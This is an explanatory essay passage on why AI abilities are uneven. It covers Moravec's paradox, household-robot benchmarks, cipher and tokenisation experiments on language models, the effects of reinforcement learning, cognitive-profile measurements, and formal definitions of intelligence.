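Yudkowsky expects human minds to contain a huge number of small optimisations, particularly in their oldest parts, and some poor design at higher levels. Deliberate reasoning evolved very late, and the older systems beneath it have had little time to adapt to it. Engineers can plan several changes together and rearrange a whole system. But a programming team can't match the total optimisation that evolution has applied to abilities such as pattern recognition, where Yudkowsky thinks humans probably have an advantage. So an engineered mind might have different strengths from ours even if it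 had to do the same things.

This contrast only partly applies to current AI. Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing a mind's subsystems to work together, whereas the developers of a language model plan its architecture and let training set the weights. Training can adjust billions of weights together, so it can make combined changes that evolution can't. But each adjustment is made only to reduce the current error, and in that respect training involves no more foresight than natural selection.

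### Are the easy things hard?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that our brains contain a billion years of evolved experience in sensing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels to us, so we underestimate the difficulty of catching a ball and overestimate that of algebra.

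If Moravec was right, the age of a skill should roughly predict how hard it will be to build. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because they find the first trivial and make no progress on the second.

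Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks in the world, divided as follows.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 400 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 400 |

Across all 1,000 tasks, what is hard for people also tends to be hard for AI, with a correlation of +0.6. But if we consider only the two groups of 100 tasks, the correlation is −1, meaning that tasks that are harder for people are easier for AI.

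Narayanan also gives counterexamples. Researchers used to cite vision, an ancient ability, as a case of the paradox, but computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012. The main ideas behind the improvement existed before Moravec published his book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips. Reasoning was also harder than it looked. Programs of the 1970s could work out how to stack blocks, but they failed outside small worlds with complete rules, because everyday reasoning requires common sense.

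Because nobody has counted the real tasks, Narayanan's sampling argument shows only that the evidence for the paradox is weak, not that the paradox is false. The argument doesn't weaken the profile claim, which requires only that people and machines differ at many tasks. Those are the tasks researchers like to talk about.

### Robots in 2026

Robots have now overtaken people at some ancient skills. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), by the engineer Wai-keung Fung in The Conversation, describes a competition in Beijing where a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But no robot can reliably do the laundry from start to finish. Unlike a running track, a T-shirt changes shape whenever you pick up a corner. Running and grasping are both much older than abstract thought, so Moravec's explanation can't easily account for why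 robots are so much better at running.

How predictable a robot's surroundings are seems a better guide to what it can do well. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots already delivered food in several cities and carried goods around warehouses. Robot arms in warehouses picked up objects with over 99% reliability, because companies can arrange a warehouse to suit them. Furniture assembly was still at an early stage. In the closest demonstration, a robot positioned planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining.

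A comparison in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a poor measure of the gap between robots' performance in simulation and in real homes. The report gives the much-repeated figure that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on a simulated test called RLBench. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks. The challenge based on this benchmark also takes place in a simulator, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains.

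Robots probably struggle with household chores largely because the chores are long. A robot gets full marks in the BEHAVIOR challenge only if it meets every goal of an activity such as cooking a meal. If a chore has ten steps and a robot has an 81% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the chore only about 12% of the time. Results also depend heavily on the system's design. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that on five of the 2026 challenge's 100 tasks, a system that used an AI agent to direct the robot's skills succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts, while a single model that controlled everything succeeded in seven.

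Tests in real homes have also begun. In September 2026 the California company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model that controls its humanoid robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, succeeding in 56% of trials, according to Veronica Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A trial counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety even once or if even one toy was left on the floor, according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure had trained the robots to do these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

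Another model in the same test had the same design and training on the chores, but had not first learned from Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. It succeeded in only 9% of trials. The robots' hands and sensors were good enough to do much better, so much of the weakness must have come from a lack of suitable data.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. The company trained robots on everyday challenges such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a version built on an ordinary vision-and-language model, without the company's earlier robot training, never succeeded. The data is scarce because people don't post instructions online for how to move your arm when you scrub a pan, which everyone already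 knows but can't put into words. Evolution may still be part of the explanation, since people are least likely to write down skills this old and unconscious.

Some failures did come from the robot's body. One of the challenges was to hang up an inside-out shirt, but its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve, so more data would not have helped.

A household robot also faces some of the limits that Griffiths described for people. Unlike a chess program, it has to respond immediately, in a house it may never have seen, and it can't practise handling the owner's dishes a million times.

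### Bostrom's list twelve years later

Language models already benefit from copying and speed. Developers can run as many copies of a model as they have chips for, and each copy has all the abilities of the original. Many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours to read them. The models also keep all of that text available at once, which no person does, although a word in a model's input isn't equivalent to one of the four or five chunks in human working memory.

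Fast processors don't speed up physical events, such as a towel falling into place. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do physical work, according to Rivière and Denain, though a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up some of the difference.

Editing a network is harder than Bostrom's comparison with brain tissue might suggest. Developers can change any weight, but they generally don't know which changes would improve a particular skill, so they train the network again. Physical Intelligence added most of its new skills this way, using less than nine hours of new data for each, which is quick by human standards for some tasks but still more like practice than replacing a file.

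Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knew everything the others had learned in the past hour. Robots already pool experience during training. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement that learned in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The company could then use it across its fleet. But the controller trained entirely in simulation, so its training included nothing that robots had learned in real homes.

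Pooling data is harder when the robots' bodies differ. The Open X-Embodiment project has collected more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, in the hope that each type can learn from the others. Fung thinks that some knowledge will transfer, such as what a shirt looks like and where its shoulders are likely to be. But a humanoid that learns folding from a robot arm's data will still have to learn to keep its balance when it reaches forward, because the arm was bolted to a table and couldn't fall over.

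## How does training produce uneven abilities?

Figure's two household-robot models had the same design but performed very differently, because they had learned from different data. Training also explains much of the unevenness of language models, sometimes well enough for researchers to predict a model's mistakes before they test it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, did this by asking what problem a model's training had prepared it to solve. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it.)

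They call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek word for goal, and biologists often reason the same way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, has better spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. Anyone who knew how the two birds feed could have guessed this. The equivalent facts about a language model are its training task, its training examples and its type of network.

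A system built for one purpose may do another badly. Our spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and we get back pain from walking on two. McCoy and colleagues expected something similar when people ask a text predictor to do an exact task, such as decoding a cipher. They predicted it would be more accurate on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less. These predictions are about which tasks are harder, and a model might still manage the harder ones with a better prompt.

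The prediction about likely answers comes from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a cipher, so P(question | answer) should be zero for all the others, and it shouldn't matter how likely the answer is as text. But a network's estimates are almost never exactly zero. Suppose a coded sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl", and the model's unreliable decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1. If "own" is 10,000 times likelier to end such a sentence, the combined odds favour "own" by 100 to 1. A model that decoded well enough to favour "owl" by a billion to one would get it right. GPT-4 wrote "own" when given this sentence, and it also turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others".

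### The cipher experiment

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use this shift in online forums to hide spoilers and hints, so it appears fairly often in a model's training data.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used a language model to replace some words with unlikely ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The coded versions of all three sets were about equally improbable as text, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the answers.

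GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and only 13% of the shuffled ones. The procedure is the same for both, so a person who worked letter by letter would have little reason to do worse on the shuffled sentences.

The size of the shift mattered even more. McCoy and colleagues always told the model which shift to use and showed it an example. GPT-4 got 82% of ordinary sentences right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every other shift. The three shifts it could handle are the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious example to use when explaining the cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. When GPT-4 failed, it often produced a famous quotation instead. Given a coded sentence about a university professor, it produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

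A comparison of sorting tasks suggests that rarity, not just difficulty, lowers scores on the rare versions of these tasks. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where both directions are common, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards isn't much harder in itself.

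GPT-4's performance doesn't match frequency perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data.

### Do reasoning models have the same weakness?

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 for a second goal besides predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran several of the same tests on an early version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, it scored 92% when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. Both scores were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

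o1 handled rare tasks much better than GPT-4 had. When asked to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Scores this close to 100% could hide a remaining difference between rare and common tasks, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote a longer chain of thought for the rare cipher than for the common one, even where it was about equally accurate on both. The extra reasoning may have compensated for a remaining difficulty.

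A chain of thought is itself text that the model predicts, so the pull towards likely words can return at any point. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) asked GPT-4o to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is the meaningless "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o described the method correctly, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". It got the second string right, perhaps because no English word is close to it.

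Familiar questions can mislead reasoning models in a similar way. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini, a later reasoning model, scored about 86% on school-level problems and 25% on versions with small changes that altered the answer. Its score rose only to 31% when the prompt said that the problems were correct as written, which suggests that the model was not mainly correcting what it took to be typing errors.

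Later cipher tests are less informative about unlikely answers. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested 18 models on all 25 shifts. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, and o3-mini scored 98.4% when set to reason at length. That is a large improvement on GPT-4 in 2023, although each item was one seven-letter word instead of a whole sentence. All the words were common, so the test couldn't show whether rare words would have been harder.

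In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested which answers models prefer when there is no right answer. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. An unbiased model would give each of the 26 options, including no shift, a probability of about 4%. All three models favoured some shifts over others. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with about four billion weights strongly favoured one shift, possibly because Caesar's cipher is famous. The leading models of 2026 are hundreds of times larger and may not share these preferences.

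Larger models seem to be better at learning rare tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed unusual tasks into pretraining data at controlled frequencies. Larger networks learned tasks that were too rare for smaller ones to learn. How often a task must appear before a model learns it therefore depends on the model's size, and some weaknesses on rare tasks should shrink as models grow.

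### A puzzle that is too easy

A large model's failures are hard to trace to its training data, because the data is vast and usually secret. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on data he generated himself.

Bhatia trained the model only on the 15 puzzle, in which you slide 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. He wrote each solution as a sentence with a vocabulary of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, and each token after that names the next tile to move. He used an ordinary puzzle-solving program to solve a million random boards, then trained the model to predict the next token in each solution.

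Before training, most of the network's moves were physically impossible. After training, it solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the same moves as the program it had learned from. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from being solved. The network made a few needless moves and lost by trying to slide a stuck tile. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

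The cause was the use of randomly shuffled boards, which are almost never close to solved. Only about one board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a training set of a million boards would probably contain none. Just two of the ten trillion possible boards are a single move from the solution. Because easy boards almost never came up as starting positions, training didn't correct the network's responses to them.

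Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from the end. Training had therefore covered that last move a million times, but always after a long string of earlier moves and never directly after the opening 16 tokens. To a person it is the same board either way, but the network's skill seems to have depended on where in the sequence the board appeared.

People usually learn in the opposite order, starting with easy boards and working up. A person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones, because every hard board becomes an easy one as they solve it. Bhatia's network did worse on boards that were less like its training data, which has little to do with what people find difficult. General language models are trained on easy and hard examples of most ordinary tasks, so their gaps should be less extreme than this one.

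### Letters inside tokens

Some odd mistakes come from the way text enters the model. To count the letter "e" in the name of the number 17, you have to recall how "seventeen" is spelled, because the numeral doesn't show you the letters. A language model doesn't see the letters of almost any word, so it has to recall them too.

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. If the tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model might receive 4821 and 997. Those numbers don't show that the first token contains one "r" and the second contains two. The model can learn this only indirectly, from text that reveals spelling, such as dictionaries, rhymes and typing errors. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's.

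Models do learn a lot of spelling this way. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, it got 99.9% of them right. When a model spells a word out, each letter becomes a token that it can use in the next step. If it instead has to say immediately how many r's a word has, it must recall the spelling and count the letters without writing anything down. Reasoning models can write the letters out before they answer.

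Tokens can't explain every mistake with letters. GPT-4 correctly joined the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. Tokens hide both letters equally, so the gap more likely exists because people make acronyms from first letters all the time and hardly ever from second letters.

Counting has a similar complication. When asked to count 29 identical letters in a row, GPT-4 answered 30. The tokeniser may have contributed by bundling several letters into one token. But across rows of 1 to 100 letters, GPT-4's accuracy followed how often each number appears in web text (a rank correlation of 0.88) more closely than the length of the row (0.76). People write 30 more often than 29, and GPT-4 tended to give the more common number when uncertain.

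### Why are mathematics and programming ahead?

In pretraining, a model learns most about whatever is common in text, and reinforcement learning then improves it most at tasks developers can score. Software can quickly check a sum or test code, but nobody has an equally good check for whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is wise. For tasks like these, developers have to rely on human judges or on another model that learned to imitate them.

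The time it takes to judge answers limits how much training is possible. A person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to judge a million essays at five minutes each. A computer can check a million sums almost instantly, and developers can also generate many of the problems automatically.

Human judgement is also less reliable. If two out of every ten attempts at a task are good, a perfect check rewards only those two. A judge who is right 70% of the time rewards, on average, 1.4 of the good attempts and 2.4 of the bad ones, so only 37% of the rewarded attempts are good. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but much more weakly.

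If judges' errors are random, they will partly cancel out over many attempts, but consistent errors are worse. If judges tend to prefer long answers, the model will learn to write long answers, and more training will strengthen the habit. Automatic checks aren't perfect either, since a program can pass all its tests and still fail in a case that nobody thought to test. But developers can usually fix that by adding another test.

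Reinforcement learning can also widen gaps that pretraining left, because it needs some successes to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If its success rate is 0.01%, that chance is 0.6%, and almost all the computing power spent on the problem is wasted. So reinforcement learning helps most with skills that the model already has in a weak form.

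Chen and colleagues say that reasoning models focus mainly on mathematics, logic and programming rather than on understanding language. Their results loosely fit this. On the cipher, o3-mini got 1.6% of items wrong and GPT-4o got 20.5% wrong. On a set of 23 tasks that mixed logic with language skills such as spotting sarcasm, the error rates were 11.1% for o3-mini and 15.9% for GPT-4o, a much smaller improvement. But the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and all of these tasks have a fixed right answer. A proper test would train one model with and without automatic checks, then have people judge both versions' essays and advice as well as their mathematics.

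Some benefits of training could spread to tasks that nobody can check. A model that learns to review its work in algebra may do the same when it plans a holiday. How far such habits carry over will affect whether the gap in ability between checkable and uncheckable tasks lasts.

### Training as a limited budget

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to describe all of this with a single theory. In their account, training can change a model's weights only by a limited total amount, and abilities become uneven because some get more of that change than others.

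At each step, training calculates a gradient *g*, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. For each ability *i* there is also a direction ∇*C*ᵢ that would improve that ability fastest. The theory gives ability *i* this share of the step:

*E*ᵢ = |∇*C*ᵢ · *g*| / Σ |∇*C*ⱼ · *g*|

The sum runs over all the abilities. An ability gets a large share when a step that reduces the training error also changes that ability a lot. The total effort that goes into ability *i*, *W*ᵢ, is its share at each step multiplied by the size of that step, added up over all of training. The efforts add up to the training budget.

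The main inequality says that uneven effort leads to uneven improvement:

*J*(*T*) ≥ α² × (1/*m*) Σ (*W*ᵢ − *W̄*)² − *K*

Here *m* is the number of abilities, *W̄* is the average effort, and *K* is an allowance for error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. *J*(*T*) is the variance of the improvements over *T* steps of training. It doesn't compare the model with people, so it differs from the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues.

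Shu and Wei assume that abilities change smoothly as the weights change, that no training step makes any ability worse, and that a unit of effort improves any ability by at least α and at most β. If α and β both equal 1 and two abilities receive 8 and 2 units of effort, they improve by 8 and 2, and *J*(*T*) is 9, whereas an even split would make it zero.

But the inequality doesn't follow from these assumptions when α and β differ. Suppose α is 1 and β is 3. Drawing receives three units of effort and improves by 1 for each, while singing receives one unit and improves by 3. Both improve by 3, so *J*(*T*) is zero, but by the inequality it should be at least 1, apart from the small allowance *K*. The proof goes wrong by using only the minimum improvement for each ability, which doesn't determine how far apart the improvements are. The assumptions do imply a weaker result, that if one ability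 gets more than β/α times as much effort as another, it must improve more, again ignoring the small allowance for error. In this example, drawing would need more than three times as much effort as singing to guarantee that it improved more.

The theory is also somewhat circular. It measures the effort that goes into an ability by how much each step changes that ability, so we should expect abilities with more effort to improve more. The theory doesn't predict which abilities will get the effort. For that we need facts like those about ciphers and puzzle boards.

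A second theorem limits the total improvement to about β times the budget, so extra effort for one ability leaves less for the rest. Shu and Wei allow for abilities that overlap. If the directions that improve programming and logic are similar, training one also helps the other, and the trade-off is milder. If the directions conflict, training one can make the other worse, although the assumptions behind the main inequality rule this out.

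Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they make five testable predictions. For example, they expect an uneven split of effort early in training to predict uneven abilities later better than model size does. They also expect larger models to improve broadly but stay uneven if the training task remains narrow. The finding that larger networks learn rarer tasks fits the first half of that prediction but leaves the second half open. Any test must start with a list of abilities and a way to measure each, and Shu and Wei accept that there is no single correct choice.

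## What do measurements of AI abilities show, and do they fit one scale?

Measuring a cognitive profile requires a list of abilities, and the best-tested list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory groups human abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and it draws on more than a century of results. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the theory, made each worth 10% of the total, and tested two of OpenAI's models. The table gives each model's marks out of ten for each ability.

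| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a score that would indicate severe amnesia in a person. Storing memories includes learning a user's preferences and sticking to them over time.

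The test caps scores at the level of a well-educated adult, so GPT-5 could not have scored more than ten for mathematics however good it was. The test can therefore reveal weaknesses, but it does not measure superhuman strengths, which are also part of a machine's profile.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information counts as generally intelligent. An ordinary average always lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is much stricter. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 and a pocket calculator would both get 0%.

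### A profile from 19,535 questions

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate. If you know only that an athlete clears 85% of her jumps, you can't predict her next one, because you don't know how high the bar was each time. It is much more useful to know that she can clear two metres.

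The researchers collected 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, followed written instructions to rate each question's demand for 18 abilities from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). The researchers dropped two abilities on which the two models' ratings didn't agree. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because questions that demand one ability often demand certain others too.

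Their statistical model then compares each system with each question. On dimension *k*, the system has a capability *c*ₖ and the question has a demand *D*ₖ, and the difference between them is the margin *m*ₖ. The margins combine into

*z* = α − log[(1/*n*) Σ e^(−*m*ₖ)]

where *n* is the number of dimensions the question demands and α is a constant shared by all the systems. The probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose α is zero and a question has a demand of 2 for language and 3 for planning. A system with a capability of 4 for language and 2 for planning has margins of 2 and −1. A plain average of the margins would give it a 62% chance of success, but this formula gives 41%, because it pays most attention to the smallest margin. Fluent language only partly makes up for poor planning.

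Prunty and colleagues ran the model in reverse to estimate the capabilities that would best explain each system's right and wrong answers. They first tried this on 20 simulated systems whose profiles they knew, and the estimated profile shapes correlated with the true ones at 0.92. Then they tested six real systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. These are the average capabilities.

| Dimension | Average capability | Right answers |
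|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 46% |

The dimensions ranked in much the same order for every system. Factual knowledge scored highest for five of the six, and scores varied much more between dimensions than between systems. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, which scored 4.25 on planning, well above its own average of 3.70. No other system scored more than 2.37 on planning. The OpenAI models were all small, such as GPT-5-nano, so a test of larger models might find more exceptions.

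The eight dimensions don't share a scale, so the table can't simply be read as a list of machine strengths and weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 4 on one ability is as hard to meet as a demand of 4 on another. If the instructions for rating object permanence (the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight) were too lenient, hard questions would get low ratings, and every system that failed them would appear to have the same weakness. The last column gives some reason to worry about this. On seven of the eight dimensions, the systems answered between 56% and 65% of the questions correctly, so most of the spread in the middle column comes from the difficulty ratings. The model also didn't clearly separate the three weakest dimensions from others.

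People might produce a similar pattern of numbers on these questions. If they did, the pattern would come from the questions and would not be evidence of how machines differ from us. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving suitable samples of the questions to people, which would show whether the pattern is shared.

### Why is it hard to see the weak spots?

In the 2023 experiment that gave the "jagged technological frontier" its name, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had management consultants do realistic tasks using AI. The AI substantially improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Presumably the consultants would have ignored the AI on the second kind of task if they could have recognised it.

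The economist Joshua Gans builds a theory around this problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. If a task *x* lies between known points *a* and *b*, its expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

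This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It also grows with the gap. At the midpoint it is 0.5 for a gap of 2 and 2 for a gap of 8.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, for an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span under their feet averages 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stood at random points, the average span under a walker's feet would be exactly twice the ordinary average.

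Suppose relying on the AI is worth 1 minus the squared error, and doing without it is worth nothing. The average squared error over a gap between pylons is one sixth of the gap's length, so the AI is worth about 0.67 in a short gap and −0.33 in a long one. A user who can't see the pylons and relies on the AI everywhere loses 0.13 per task on average. A user who can see them, and doesn't use the AI in the long gaps, gains 0.13 per task with the same AI. Doubling the number of pylons would make the AI worth relying on even for a user who can't see them, but 80% of tasks would still fall in the longer gaps. This is how Gans explains why surprising failures persist while average scores improve.

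The paradox misleads only a tester who counts each span once. A benchmark that drew tasks at random from those people actually do would give the 6.8-metre figure rather than the 5-metre one. Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. But many people ask common questions, which training covers best, so they should run into fewer long spans than his model predicts.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

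A test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure. A bar exam may have it for law graduates, but Mitchell pointed out in The Yale Review that the exam's designers assumed test-takers had not memorised a large part of the internet. In her example, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming benchmark problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so the benchmark was probably measuring memory on the older problems.

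In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a lecture at a 2025 AI conference, Mitchell recommends evaluating AI with the methods that psychologists use with animals and babies. Her main example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who tapped out the answers to sums. An official inquiry decided in 1904 that his abilities were genuine, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw a slight change of expression, which questioners couldn't suppress even when they tried. Sums that would test a schoolchild's arithmetic were therefore testing his ability to read faces.

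Mitchell and Martha Lewis looked for something similar in language models. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did better than people on most of a set of analogy puzzles, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Lewis rewrote such puzzles with the alphabet in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

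Her group also studied correct answers. In puzzles from a set called ConceptARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The group gave the puzzles to people and to three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked them to state the rule as well. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models stated a rule that was wrong or that happened to fit the examples without using the intended concept. A correct grid is therefore weaker evidence that the solver used the intended concept when the solver is a model, although both people and models may state a different rule from the one they used.

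A test designed for humans can also underrate a machine. The models did much better on this kind of puzzle when they received the grids as rows of numbers than as pictures. If testers had used only pictures, they would have mistaken a weakness in the models' vision for a weakness in their reasoning.

Mitchell's argument leaves open the possibility that some human tests are useful for machines. We need evidence to tell whether a high score on one test predicts success elsewhere, and the answer can differ between people and machines. She makes a strong case for checking, especially before using a single human exam to declare that a machine has overtaken us.

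### One formula for every mind

Another response is to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
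- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit rewards so that the total is never more than 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
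- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

One test environment is a game in which an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

Each environment μ has the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favour simple ones because of Occam's razor. This is the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to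 Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

The choice of weights can decide who comes first. Suppose there are only two environments, and two agents earn these rewards.

| | Guessing game | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the shortest program is 3 bits long for the game and 5 bits for the maze, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.106 and Agent B 0.091, so A is rated more intelligent. If the reference machine instead has a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze program shrinks to 2 bits and its weight rises to 1/4. Agent A then scores 0.150 and Agent B 0.288, although neither agent has changed.

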